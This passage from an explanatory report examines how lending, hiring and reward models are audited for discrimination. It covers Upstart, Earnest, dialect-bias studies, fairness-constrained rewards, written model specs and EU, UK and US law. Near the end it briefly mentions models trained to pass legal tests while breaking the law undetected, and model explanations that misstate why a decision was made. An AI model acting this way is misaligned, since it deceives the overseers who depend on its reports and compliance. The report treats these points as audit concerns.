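Laufer and colleagues use an extreme example to show why success on old records proves little. Suppose a court measures a model's accuracy on the lender's original data and its disparity on people who applied later. A claimant could propose a rule that approves only those who repaid in the original data, plus every later applicant. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the original data and show no disparity among later applicants, but it would be useless because it can't tell new applicants apart. Complex models can come close to such a rule by memorising their training data.

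They therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that is "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. Developers normally project this by testing the model on records they have kept aside. In court there may be no unseen records left, so a judge would have to consider, for example, whether the proposed model is much more complex than the original and so more likely to have memorised the data.

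Suppose two models looked identical in development, the firm picked one, and a year of applications then showed that the other would have had a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues think a court should ignore the new data when judging whether the firm did anything wrong, but consider them when deciding what the firm should do next.

Repayment data also exist only for people who got a loan. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test for this problem. The test's starting assumption is that no less discriminatory alternative exists, and failing to reject that assumption means little when there are few records. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) studies how claimants with limited computing power and limited information about the company's model might show that an alternative exists.

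### Two limits, and why they are weak

A firm might argue that closing the gap is mathematically impossible without losing accuracy. Laufer and colleagues work out when this is true. They measure a model's usefulness as

*U* = share of good borrowers approved − *λ* × share of bad borrowers approved

where *λ* sets how much the firm minds approving bad borrowers. A perfect model has *U* = 1, but if the groups repay at different rates, it also approves them at different rates. To close the gap, the firm must refuse some good borrowers in the group that repays more often or approve some bad ones in the other. Taking the cheaper option gives the highest usefulness possible with no gap:

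*U*\* = 1 − min(*n*₁/*n*₊, *λn*₂/*n*₋) × (*r*₁ − *r*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their repayment rates (*r*₁ is the higher), and *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the total numbers of good and bad borrowers. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, 60% of the first and 50% of the second would repay, and *λ* is 1. There are then 1,100 good borrowers and 900 bad ones. Refusing 100 good borrowers in the first group closes the gap with the smallest loss of *U*, so *U*\* is 1,000 ÷ 1,100, or about 0.91. A realistic model that approves 85% of good borrowers and 25% of bad ones has a *U* of 0.60, so some rule with no gap must be at least as useful.

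The limit is weak because it affects only models that are already almost perfect. But the formula assumes that the firm knows in advance who will repay, so although it rebuts the argument that no better rule could exist, it doesn't show that a developer could find one.

The other limit is computational. A lender that sorts applicants into 50 profiles and makes the same decision for everyone with a given profile has 2⁵⁰ possible policies, about 1.1 quadrillion. Approving a profile widens or narrows the gap by some amount, so finding a policy that closes it exactly is like finding numbers in a long list that add up to a particular total. Laufer and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

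This limit is weak too, because getting close to the smallest possible gap is much easier than finding it exactly. They give an efficient method that comes within any chosen margin of it, provided the firm knows the make-up of the population. If the law ignores trivial improvements, a firm can't excuse itself by saying the exact minimum is too hard to compute.

### Changing the target

All these methods take the target as given, so a developer who uses them can wrongly approve a biased target. The invented company's model predicted managers' ratings perfectly and so missed 15 good workers in group B. Any model that made different predictions would get at least one rating wrong, so a search that required equal accuracy would find no alternative. Only a different target could help those workers, just as predicting illness instead of cost selected more Black patients.

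It is hard to tell whether the new target works as well as the old one. If one model predicts managers' ratings with 85% accuracy and another predicts how many customers' problems an employee solves with 75% accuracy, ratings may just be easier to predict. To compare the two targets, the developer needs a third measure that is closer to the aim than either of them. Here, the company could have outside assessors score recordings of employees' work without knowing who the employees are.

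Suppose it does this for 500 employees from each group, none of whom were in the training data, and each model then selects 200 of the 1,000.

| | Predicts managers' ratings | Predicts problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on its own target | 85% | 75% |
| Selected employees the assessors rate as good | 140 of 200 | 144 of 200 |
| Selected from groups A and B | 125 and 75 | 105 and 95 |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.60 | 0.90 |

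The first row doesn't help the company choose between the models. In the second row, both models seem to find good workers about equally often, and in the last row the second model does better. A difference of four good workers could easily be due to chance, and the company would need around 4,000 selected employees per model to establish a difference of two percentage points. It should therefore decide in advance how large a loss in performance would matter, and assess enough people to detect it.

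The assessors must also score people whom neither model selects, or the company won't know which good workers both models miss. The third measure may be biased too. If the assessors mark down an accent that is common in group B, the comparison will favour whichever target has the same bias. The company should check this on a smaller sample, for example by giving assessors transcripts instead of recordings.

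A developer with a good third measure could train on it directly, but collecting enough data is often too expensive, since a few thousand assessments may be enough to compare two models but not to train one. The same kind of comparison can also test the weights in a scoring formula. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court found that such evidence was missing for the reweighted firefighters' exams. If no third measure exists, accuracy figures can't settle the choice between targets, and the developer has to decide by reasoning about what the system is meant to achieve.

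### How lenders search

American lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about this testing for *The Fair Lending Model*. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair lending law described a dedicated team. Lenders typically check each input for proxies, test the riskiest models for disparate effects and look for an alternative if they find any.

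Most lenders use "drop-one" analysis, in which they remove one input, retrain the model and see whether the gap shrinks. A model with 100 inputs yields only 100 alternatives, and removing one input may not shrink the gap much if other inputs carry the same information. One engineer said the method no longer works. A few lenders build thousands of models with different designs and choose the fairest whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the original's.

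A lender may not use the alternative a developer finds, because business managers decide how much performance to give up. Some accept no loss, and one interviewee described modellers who argued over a difference in the sixth decimal place. Two interviewees thought this was inconsistent, because lenders routinely let a model's performance decline by several per cent before retraining it.

Fear of a disparate-treatment claim also limits the search. Many lenders don't let their modellers see data on race, or even the results of discrimination tests. One engineer described colleagues who were told to change a model but not told what was wrong with it. Another lender gives its modellers a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they may run it, so that they can't work out race from repeated results.

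Some searches are mainly for show. One engineer said many institutions want a "credible performance" of searching to satisfy regulators, and a lawyer said their firm often skipped testing for models built on ordinary credit data. The study shows that these practices occur but not how common they are, because the interviewees do not represent all lenders and none worked at a small one.

The lenders said they worried more about regulators' inspections than about lawsuits. Since the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator in this area, has removed disparate-impact liability from the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Lenders now have less reason to search for less discriminatory alternatives, although courts have consistently found that the Act itself covers disparate impact.

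### Upstart: how equal is equal?

Upstart runs an online lending platform whose models consider borrowers' education as well as their credit. In 2020, after criticism that this could penalise graduates of historically Black colleges, it agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model for two campaign groups. The last of the firm's four public reports is *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (Relman Colfax, 2024).

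Before the tests began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' entrance exam scores to grouping them by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the figures so that minority-serving colleges had the same average as the rest. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn 10% above the average for such colleges now counts the same as another college whose graduates earn 10% above the average for the rest.

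Relman Colfax found no strong evidence that any single input was a proxy for race, but it found a significant gap in approvals for Black applicants. It also found an alternative model that would have narrowed the gap, and thought it was probably viable. Upstart updated its model before the firm finished its analysis, so the firm recommended a method for future searches instead of the alternative.

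Relman Colfax and Upstart never agreed on how well an alternative model must perform. Suppose the current model's accuracy is 80% but could plausibly turn out to be between 79% and 81%. Relman Colfax would accept an alternative measured at 79.5% because it falls within that range. Upstart compares the two models directly. Since both are tested on the same loans, this can show that the half-point difference is real even though each model's accuracy is uncertain. Relman Colfax replied that a real difference may still be too small to matter.

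Upstart argued that its investors are highly sensitive to accuracy and that the proposed method would hurt its business too much. Relman Colfax conceded that a court might agree, but warned that if an alternative must match the original model's accuracy exactly, lenders will rarely adopt one, because they have already tuned the original to be as accurate as possible. Upstart proposed its own alternative, which it claimed could substantially reduce disparities, but Relman Colfax did not validate the claim.

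Upstart accepted most of the other recommendations. It now searches for alternatives whenever a group's selection-rate ratio is below 0.90, but because of the cost, it plans to use its newest search technique only when the ratio is below 0.80.

### Earnest: a school's record as a borrower's score

On 10 July 2025, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, as Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025) report in *Disparate Impact Lives*. Until September 2017, Earnest's formula for refinancing student loans included the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default. Two applicants with the same income and debts could get different scores because of how other people from their colleges had repaid their loans.

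The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged in its *Assurance of Discontinuance* that this variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised, and that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. It also alleged that Earnest designed a later model at least partly to replicate its earlier lending decisions. If so, any bias in those decisions became part of the new model's target.

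Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them. The settlement gives no approval rates, so it doesn't show how large the disparity was or whether another variable would have predicted default just as well. It bans Earnest from using the Cohort Default Rate or a college's rank in its models. It also requires tests every year and after events such as a model update or a credible employee complaint. The case relied partly on state consumer protection law, which a change in federal policy does not repeal.

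### Searching until the number looks good

Critics object that firms will keep trying models until one fairness figure looks acceptable. Even an honest firm can get a misleading figure this way. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 percentage points, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best-looking model will show a gap of about 5 points by luck, but its gap on new applicants will be about 10.

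A firm can also get the fairness score it wants by changing how it measures fairness. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites research in which different evaluation choices gave a single model very different fairness scores. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) warns that developers can exploit this freedom to satisfy a regulator's metric without making their models fairer.

The main safeguard against a lucky result is to test the chosen model once, on records the developer has not used before. To prevent deliberate manipulation, the developer should write down the groups, the measure of disparity and the acceptable loss of performance before starting, and log every model it tries. Limiting the number of attempts also helps, although the lender that did this was trying to protect data on race.

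Relman Colfax also checked alternative models for side effects. It would not recommend one that helped one group but created a significant disparity for another, significantly worsened an existing disparity, or made predictions meaningfully less accurate for a protected group. For example, it would reject a model that reduced the disparity for Black applicants but created a significant one for women.

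Even an honest search changes which individuals lose out. In the invented lending example, Model 2 refuses five good borrowers from group A whom Model 1 would have approved. They have no better claim to a loan than the five good borrowers from group B whom only Model 2 approves, but each of them has still been refused by mistake. Gillis and colleagues therefore recommend combining a search with protections for individuals, such as a right to recourse, which gives refused applicants some way to obtain a different decision.

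## How can learned reward models and written rules of behaviour be tested?

An auditor can test the objective behind a general-purpose chatbot, usually by changing one detail of a text, such as its dialect, and checking whether the score or the answer changes. A lender looking for a fairer model can count the loans each version would approve, but a chatbot's developer has no single decision to count. One customer may use the model to draft letters and another to rank job applicants, and the developer may never hear about either.

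### Why general-purpose models are harder to audit

To build a reward model, developers usually collect pairs of answers to the same question and record which answer people prefer. They then train the model to give the preferred answer a higher score. The standard formula turns the two scores, *r*₁ and *r*₂, into a probability:

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and scores of 2 and 1 give 73%. Nobody has to write down what makes an answer good, so an auditor has no list of weights to inspect. The raters' habits become part of the target, as managers' habits did in the example of the company that predicted its own staff ratings. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rejected Dialects* that there is also little public information about who the raters are.

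The effects are also harder to count, because they may show up in how warmly a chatbot replies, what it refuses to discuss or how good its advice is. Someone who gets a vaguer answer about a medical test is worse off, but a selection-rate ratio doesn't measure that harm. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) explains that American discrimination law applies in the ordinary way when a language model decides whom to interview, but that many other uses involve no such decision. It adds that long conversations are difficult to recreate in a test, and that users can change a model's settings after release.

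### How a paired test works

Linguists have a technique called the matched guise, in which people listen to recordings in different dialects or languages and rate the speakers. An auditor can do the same with a model by giving it two texts that mean the same thing but differ in dialect, or two identical CVs with different names. The scores should match. If they don't, the usual summary is the effect size:

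*d* = average difference between the paired scores ÷ standard deviation of those differences

If the mainstream English version scores 0.3 higher on average and the standard deviation is 0.6, *d* is 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation lets auditors compare reward models that score on different scales.

If the dialect version in a pair is also clumsier, the test measures clumsiness as well as dialect. One precaution is to add a control, such as the original text with random typing errors. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) did this with reasoning problems. Rewriting the problems in African American Language, which some researchers call African American Vernacular English, cut language models' accuracy by 3.09 percentage points. Typing errors, odd capitals and translation into other languages cut it by 0.04 to 1.23 points, so unusual text alone doesn't explain the models' difficulty with the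 dialect.

### Do reward models penalise African American Language?

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 questions from a standard benchmark. Each question comes with two answers, one of which is marked as better. The researchers used software to rewrite the questions and answers in African American Language, then checked how often each model still gave the better answer the higher score. All 17 models did worse on the rewritten versions, by 1 to 7 percentage points (4 on average). The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

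In some of the errors, the dialect of the question changed whether a refusal got the higher score. When a question in mainstream English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model gave the higher score to a refusal, but when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a number. For a question about where to have a sick dog put down, another model gave the higher score to a sympathetic answer that suggested seeing a vet when the question was in mainstream English, and to a bare refusal when it was in African American Language.

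Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the texts themselves. On the software's rewrites, every model scored mainstream English higher, with *d* between 0.44 and 1.03. But on 2,365 pairs written by people, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference. Part of this contrast may have arisen because the reward models penalised awkward writing in the software's rewrites. In an earlier validation, speakers of African American Language gave one of the software's two components 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. The human-written pairs avoid this problem, but most are tweets, which reward models don't normally score, and they have no question attached.

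Elle ran a different test on ten reward models, varying the dialect of the question while keeping the same correct answer. Eight of the ten models scored the two versions significantly differently, but which dialect scored higher depended on the task. Averaged across the models, questions about algorithms scored 0.43 higher in mainstream English, while planning questions scored 0.14 higher and logic questions 0.08 higher in African American Language. Scores for maths questions did not differ significantly. All the effects were small, with *d* no larger than 0.25. For one developer's models, the average gap reversed after further training, from 0.41 in favour of mainstream English to 0.19 in favour of African American Language.

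| What varies | What stays the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect of the question and both answers | Which answer is better | All 17 models less accurate in African American Language |
| Dialect of the answer | A question in African American Language | All 17 models score the mainstream answer higher |
| Dialect of a human-written text | No question | Mixed |
| Dialect of the question | The answer | Direction depends on the task |

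The two studies measure different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Suppose a reward model lowers the score of every answer to a question written in African American Language by 0.4. Both *r*₁ and *r*₂ fall by 0.4, so *r*₁ − *r*₂ stays the same, and so does the model's choice between the answers. A gap like the one in the last row may therefore have little effect on a chatbot whose training compares answers to the same question. It would matter more if the developer compared scores across questions, for example to discard low-scoring conversations.

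The first two rows are more worrying, because a reward model that picks the worse answer more often for one group's questions will train a chatbot to serve that group less well. In the second row, *d* ranged from 0.34 to 0.85 in favour of the mainstream answer, so training would push the chatbot towards mainstream English even when the user writes in another dialect. Both results depend on the software's rewrites, however, so a benchmark written by speakers of the dialect would be better evidence.

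Elle's results are a reason not to rely on a single bias score for a reward model, because a penalty on one task and a bonus on another can average out to near zero. An auditor should report each task separately and repeat the test after each stage of training.

### Whose opinions earn high scores?

Many questions have no correct answer, so a reward model can favour one group's opinions without making an error. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with American opinion surveys covering 493 questions and 60 demographic groups. It converted each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages, then measured how closely these matched the share of each group that chose each answer.

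Suppose a question has two answers, which a model scores 2 and 1. The formula converts these scores to 73% and 27%. If 60% of one group chose the first answer, the difference is 13 points and the agreement is 0.87. If only 40% of another group chose it, the agreement is 0.67.

The models agreed most with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Overall agreement varied a lot between models, but the order of the groups was fairly consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Chatbots trained with any of these models might therefore favour similar groups. Telling the models to answer as a member of a particular group made little difference and did not reliably bring them closer to that group's views.

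The percentages depend partly on the scale of the scores. Doubling the scores to 4 and 2 would keep the answers in the same order but raise 73% to 88%, which could change the agreement with every group. Elle also gathered most of the data between July and September 2024. More importantly, a model that agrees with one group's political views does not necessarily treat other groups worse, so the survey comparison can only suggest where to look for a disadvantage.

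The same study tested for stereotypes, and the results were much less consistent. Some models tended to score the stereotyped answer highest, while others favoured the answer that there was not enough information. One model never chose the "not enough information" answer.

### Adding a fairness constraint to the reward

A developer who finds a disparity in a reward model can try to train it out. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add a constraint on the difference between groups. For each pair of answers, the reward model gives a probability that people would prefer the answer they actually preferred. In its simplest version, the constraint requires the average of this probability to be nearly the same for every group:

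|average for group A − average for group B| ≤ *γ*

If the averages are 80% and 70% and the tolerance *γ* is 5 points, the model breaks the constraint because the gap is 10 points. Training then adds a penalty, as in the earlier formula that combined prediction error with *λ* times the gap. But here the developer chooses the tolerance, and the training process adjusts *λ*, raising it while the gap is too large. Another version compares only people who share a characteristic that may legitimately matter, such as age for an educational chatbot.

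Choi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the remaining gap exceeds the tolerance by no more than roughly

*ρ* + *R*/√*T* + √(log(1/*δ*)/*n*)

Here *ρ* is the error from stopping each round of training early, *R* is the largest penalty allowed, *T* is the number of rounds, *n* is the number of examples from the smallest group, and *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails. More computation reduces the first two terms. Only more data reduces the last, and halving it takes four times as many examples from the smallest group. A further theorem states that a chatbot trained on the constrained reward will be at least as fair as one trained on the ordinary reward, apart from a similar small margin.

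The researchers trained reward models on conversations rated by people whose demographic details were known. They then tested the models on BBQ, a benchmark that describes two people and asks, for example, which one committed a crime. In the ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is that nobody can tell. A bias score of zero means the wrong answers lean neither towards stereotypes nor against them. These are the results for the simplest constraint on ambiguous questions.

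| Language model | Bias score, original → constrained | Correct answers, original → constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 → 6.8 | 63.9% → 63.2% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 → 9.2 | 42.1% → 46.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 → 9.1 | 59.0% → 59.2% |

Bias fell in all three models with almost no loss of accuracy. But the table compares the constrained reward models with the original language models, not with reward models trained on the same conversations without the constraint, so some of the improvement may come from the conversations rather than from the constraint. All three models are also very small by current standards.

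Another difference is that the guarantee concerns how well the reward model reproduces people's preferences in each group, while the BBQ benchmark tests for stereotypes. A reward model that reproduced every preference perfectly would satisfy the constraint with a gap of zero, even if raters in all groups marked down answers in African American Language. This makes the constraint "bias preserving", in the terms Wachter and colleagues use.

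In these tests, Choi and colleagues used the reward models to pick an answer from a list or the least toxic of ten replies. None of the tests involved a decision about a real person, such as whether to offer a job or a loan, so an employer could not cite a lower BBQ score as evidence that its hiring software has no disparate effect.

### Why a low bias score may not predict discrimination

Zollo and colleagues give an example of how a reassuring score can mislead. They generated 250 CVs for a social worker's job and made four copies of each, identical except for a name and email address typical of a white, Black, Asian or Hispanic applicant. Five small language models summarised the CVs, and another model played a hiring manager who read the summaries and chose whom to interview.

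ROUGE, a common measure of summary quality, counts how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. For all five models, ROUGE scores differed by no more than 0.02 between groups, and Llama-2-7B scored highest. But when the simulated manager read Llama-2-7B's summaries, it selected white applicants at a rate about 5% higher than Black or Hispanic applicants. With Gemma-2-2B, whose ROUGE score was slightly lower, the largest gap in selection rates was under 2%. A developer who relied on ROUGE alone could have chosen Llama-2-7B and reported that it was fair.

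For example, a third model's summary for "Diego Hernandez" scored 0.42 on ROUGE, and its summary for "John Harris" scored 0.33. But Harris's summary was longer and more positive and praised his interpersonal skills more highly, and only he got an interview. The researchers compared length, tone and words suggesting emotional intelligence or reliability across all the summaries, and these measures did identify the models with larger interview gaps. When they removed names before Llama-2-7B wrote its summaries and restored the names for the manager, the bias was much smaller, so most of it came from the summaries.

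Zollo and colleagues did not intend the experiment as a realistic simulation of hiring. No human manager took part, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the 5% is not an estimate for software that employers use now. The experiment does show that an auditor should trace a model's output through to the resulting decision.

Testing one text at a time can understate discriminatory effects if employers also use the model to compare applicants directly. Suppose a model scores a letter in mainstream English 7.1 out of 10 and the same letter in another dialect 7.0. The scores are nearly equal, but when the model has to choose between the two letters, it may pick the mainstream version every time.

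Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested language models for dialect bias using 2,019 tweets in African American Language and versions rewritten in mainstream English. The models rated each tweet for 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. They rated the African American Language versions more negatively when rating tweets singly, and the gap was generally larger when they rated both versions together, though not in every Llama model tested. Training a model to give both versions the same ratings reduced the gap for some traits when it rated tweets singly, but the improvement did not consistently carry over to side-by-side ratings.

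Mire's and Elle's dialect studies drew on the same collection of tweets, so they are less independent than they look, and tweets differ from job applications. Despite these limits, an auditor should still test an employer's software on rankings if it ranks applicants against each other.

Searching for offensive output has a similar weakness. Zollo and colleagues used seven language models to write questions designed to provoke hostile remarks about women, and put them to four chatbots. Llama3-8B clearly had the weakest protection across all the questions, but it appeared to have the strongest when tested only on those written by Mistral-7B. A developer who used only one model to write the questions could therefore, even in good faith, have chosen the worst of the four chatbots to release.

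### Testing a written rule

Developers also publish objectives in ordinary language, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which describe how the models should behave. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, note that the 2025 version of the Model Spec explains a principle such as "uphold fairness" with only a few short scenarios. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the wording alone how a model will apply the principle, and has to test the model.

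Companies that build products on these models add their own instructions. Suppose an employer uses a chatbot to shortlist applicants by their written answers and tells it to "prefer standard professional language", an instruction that mentions no group. To test it, an auditor could take 400 answers, have speakers of African American Language write a second version of each with the same content, run the software on both versions with and without the instruction, and compare the results.

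| Instruction about language | Mainstream versions shortlisted | Dialect versions shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 46% | 0.92 |
| "Prefer standard professional language" | 54% | 27% | 0.50 |
| "Prefer answers a customer would understand" | 51% | 45% | 0.88 |

Only the instruction changes between rows, so it accounts for most of the gap in the second row. Courts apply the same "but for" reasoning to other rules. The small gap in the first row comes from the model itself, and rewording the instruction would not remove it.

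The 0.50 ratio compares versions of a text, so it doesn't measure the difference between groups of applicants. If 30% of Black applicants and 2% of white applicants wrote in the dialect, and their answers were otherwise equally good, the employer would shortlist 45.9% of Black applicants and 53.5% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.86. The paired test shows how much the rule disadvantages someone who writes in the dialect, and the group comparison shows how that disadvantage is distributed between groups. An auditor needs both, because a claimant in an indirect discrimination case has to show a disadvantage to a group.

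The employer would then have to justify the rule. Standard English may be a real need in a job that involves writing formal letters, but the rule is hard to defend for a job stacking shelves. Even for a job dealing with customers, the third row suggests an alternative that does far less harm, provided it selects equally good staff.

A rule about a chatbot's own style selects nobody, so it needs a different measure. An auditor could compare how often users of each dialect get correct, useful answers with and without the rule "Reply in formal English". The alternative rule "Reply in the style the user writes in" may not be better. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The developer should ask the people affected before assuming which rule disadvantages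 them.

### Can proportionality settle conflicts between written values?

Written values can conflict. A model may be meant to follow instructions and treat people fairly, but the employer's language rule can bring these aims into conflict. Kolt and colleagues say that most approaches to alignment, meaning efforts to make AI act on human values, offer little help with such conflicts. Anthropic's original constitution contained conflicting values and gave limited guidance on resolving them, a shortcoming the revised version is meant to address. The 2025 Model Spec ranked its rules in a "chain of command", but hard cases remained.

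Kolt and colleagues argue that developers could borrow law's long-established methods for weighing competing interests, such as proportionality. They also argue that law made by democratic institutions has a legitimacy that company-written rules lack, and that court decisions are easier to check because courts have to give reasons.

Proportionality would give the model, or the people who write its specification, a fixed order of questions to ask about the language rule. When the model reached the question about less harmful alternatives, it might suggest the instruction about customers instead of just obeying or refusing. This is more useful than an instruction to "be fair", which gives no guidance when being fair means giving up something else.

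*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) compares a model interpreting written principles to a judge. When several readings of the rules fit past cases, a judge chooses between them based on values such as justice or good policy. The main difficulty with this is that somebody has to decide whose values count. Two judges can weigh the same facts differently, and so could two models, or one model asked twice.

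Kolt and colleagues accept that law is a limited guide, because it doesn't cover many ethical questions, some laws are unjust, and developers could train models to pass legal tests while breaking the law in ways that are hard to detect. They therefore treat legal compliance as a minimum. Their paper is a survey and research agenda, and it reports no experiment in which proportionality made a model's decisions fairer.

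Judging proportionality requires evidence about groups, but a model in a single conversation usually has information about only one person. It cannot determine from one application what share of Black applicants the language rule would exclude. The developer or the employer can find out by testing many applications, so they have to do most of the weighing when they write the rule.

Auditors still need such tests even if they ask the model to explain its decisions. Kolt and colleagues note that current methods of explaining a model's output are often unreliable. A model's stated reason for rejecting an answer may be that it was unclear, when the actual cause was its dialect. An auditor can check by submitting the same answer in mainstream English.

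## What must developers do before deployment, and what more could be required?

As of December 2026, neither European nor American law generally requires developers to justify an AI objective before releasing it. The European Union has passed rules that come close, but in July 2026 it postponed them until December 2027. In Britain, public bodies must consider possible discrimination before using a system. US federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law, so private lawsuits and state laws now matter more. One of those lawsuits, against the software company Workday, may decide whether American developers need a justification of their own.

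### The European Union: duties that start later

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software for recruitment, credit scoring, school admissions and public benefits. Recruitment includes targeted job advertising, so the Act may well cover Facebook's delivery of job ads. The Act's term for a developer is "provider", which also covers a company that has someone else build a system and sells it under its own name (Eduverse, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the Act's opening chapter).

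The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current text of the main duty on data. It requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data are "supposed to measure and represent". They must also look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, and take appropriate measures against them. An annex published by the Commission also requires the technical file to state "what the system is designed to optimise for" and explain the key design choices.

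Together, these duties nearly require developers to examine their target variable. A developer who had to write "we assume that cost represents illness" would at least have a claim to test. But neither provision requires the developer to try another target or to show that the chosen one justifies its effect on a group. Developers of most high-risk software also certify their own compliance.

Deployers, not developers, must carry out the Act's fundamental-rights impact assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, they must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those groups, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if harm occurs. The law firm Freshfields explains that the duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness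 or to price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. An ordinary company that uses AI to choose its staff is therefore exempt, even though recruitment software is high-risk.

| Duty | Who bears it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Examine data for bias and document the objective | Developers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
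| Fundamental-rights impact assessment | Public bodies and the other deployers above | From 2 December 2027 |
| Document what a general-purpose model optimises for | Developers of such models, with some exceptions | Since 2 August 2025 for new models |
| Data protection impact assessment | Whoever decides how to use the personal data, usually the deployer | Since May 2018 |

The third duty appears in a copy of the Act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Under it, the developer of a new chatbot model may already have to document the model's objective, while the developer of a hiring model has another year. The fourth duty is the closest current EU law comes to a proportionality test before deployment, because the organisation must assess whether its use of personal data is necessary and proportionate. But the deployer who carries out this assessment may not know why the developer chose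 a particular target.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main date for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, largely because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the delay mostly gives the EU more time. She mainly objects that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, a problem that a later date doesn't solve.

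Systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A developer could therefore release a hiring model in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged to private employers. The exemption may discourage corrections, since replacing a biased target would probably count as a significant change and trigger all the duties. This is an inference from the regulation's text, and no court has ruled on it.

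Since 27 July 2026, EU law has allowed developers and deployers of any AI system to use specially protected data, such as data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data would not be enough, keep the protected data from other parties and delete them afterwards. This permission explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk.

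The postponement does not affect discrimination law. A European employer whose software puts women at a disadvantage must already justify that disadvantage, whether or not anyone has completed a technical file.

### Britain: the buyer has to ask

Under the Equality Act 2010, British public authorities must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. This "public sector equality duty" also applies to private companies when they carry out public functions, but not to a company that only sells software to a public authority.

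The Court of Appeal applied the duty to AI in *Bridges* (2020). Ed Bridges had challenged South Wales Police's trials of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. The supplier treated its training data as a trade secret, so the police could not check the data for imbalances between groups. The court accepted that a supplier might have commercial reasons for secrecy, but held that this did not relieve the police of their own duty. The police had breached it by never checking, directly or through an independent test, that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias.

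The breach was the failure to find out whether the software was biased. The court did not find that it was, and Mr Bridges did not have to prove it. Authorities must consider equality before adopting a policy and keep doing so afterwards, which suits AI systems whose effects may change.

The duty governs how an authority reaches a decision, not what it decides. A police force could therefore test its software, find a disparity, consider it carefully and still deploy the software, although it might then face a claim of indirect discrimination. *Bridges* affects developers mainly through their customers, because a public authority that cannot get evidence about bias from one supplier has a legal reason to choose another.

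### The retreat of US federal agencies

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to end the use of disparate-impact liability wherever possible. It directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority and to review the rules behind them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, followed on 7 August 2026 by abandoning disparate impact in discrimination cases (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the agency argued that such cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race.

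An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the effect of the retreat depends on whether private individuals can sue without the agency.

| Agency and field | What it has done | Can individuals still sue over a disparate effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (jobs) | Decided in September 2025 to close its pending disparate-impact complaints; plans to rescind its 1978 guidelines | Yes, the text of Title VII provides for it |
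| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (credit) | Removed disparate impact from its rules | Probably, though the statute does not mention it |
| Department of Housing and Urban Development (housing) | Proposed in January 2026 to delete its rules on disparate impact | Yes, under a 2015 Supreme Court decision |
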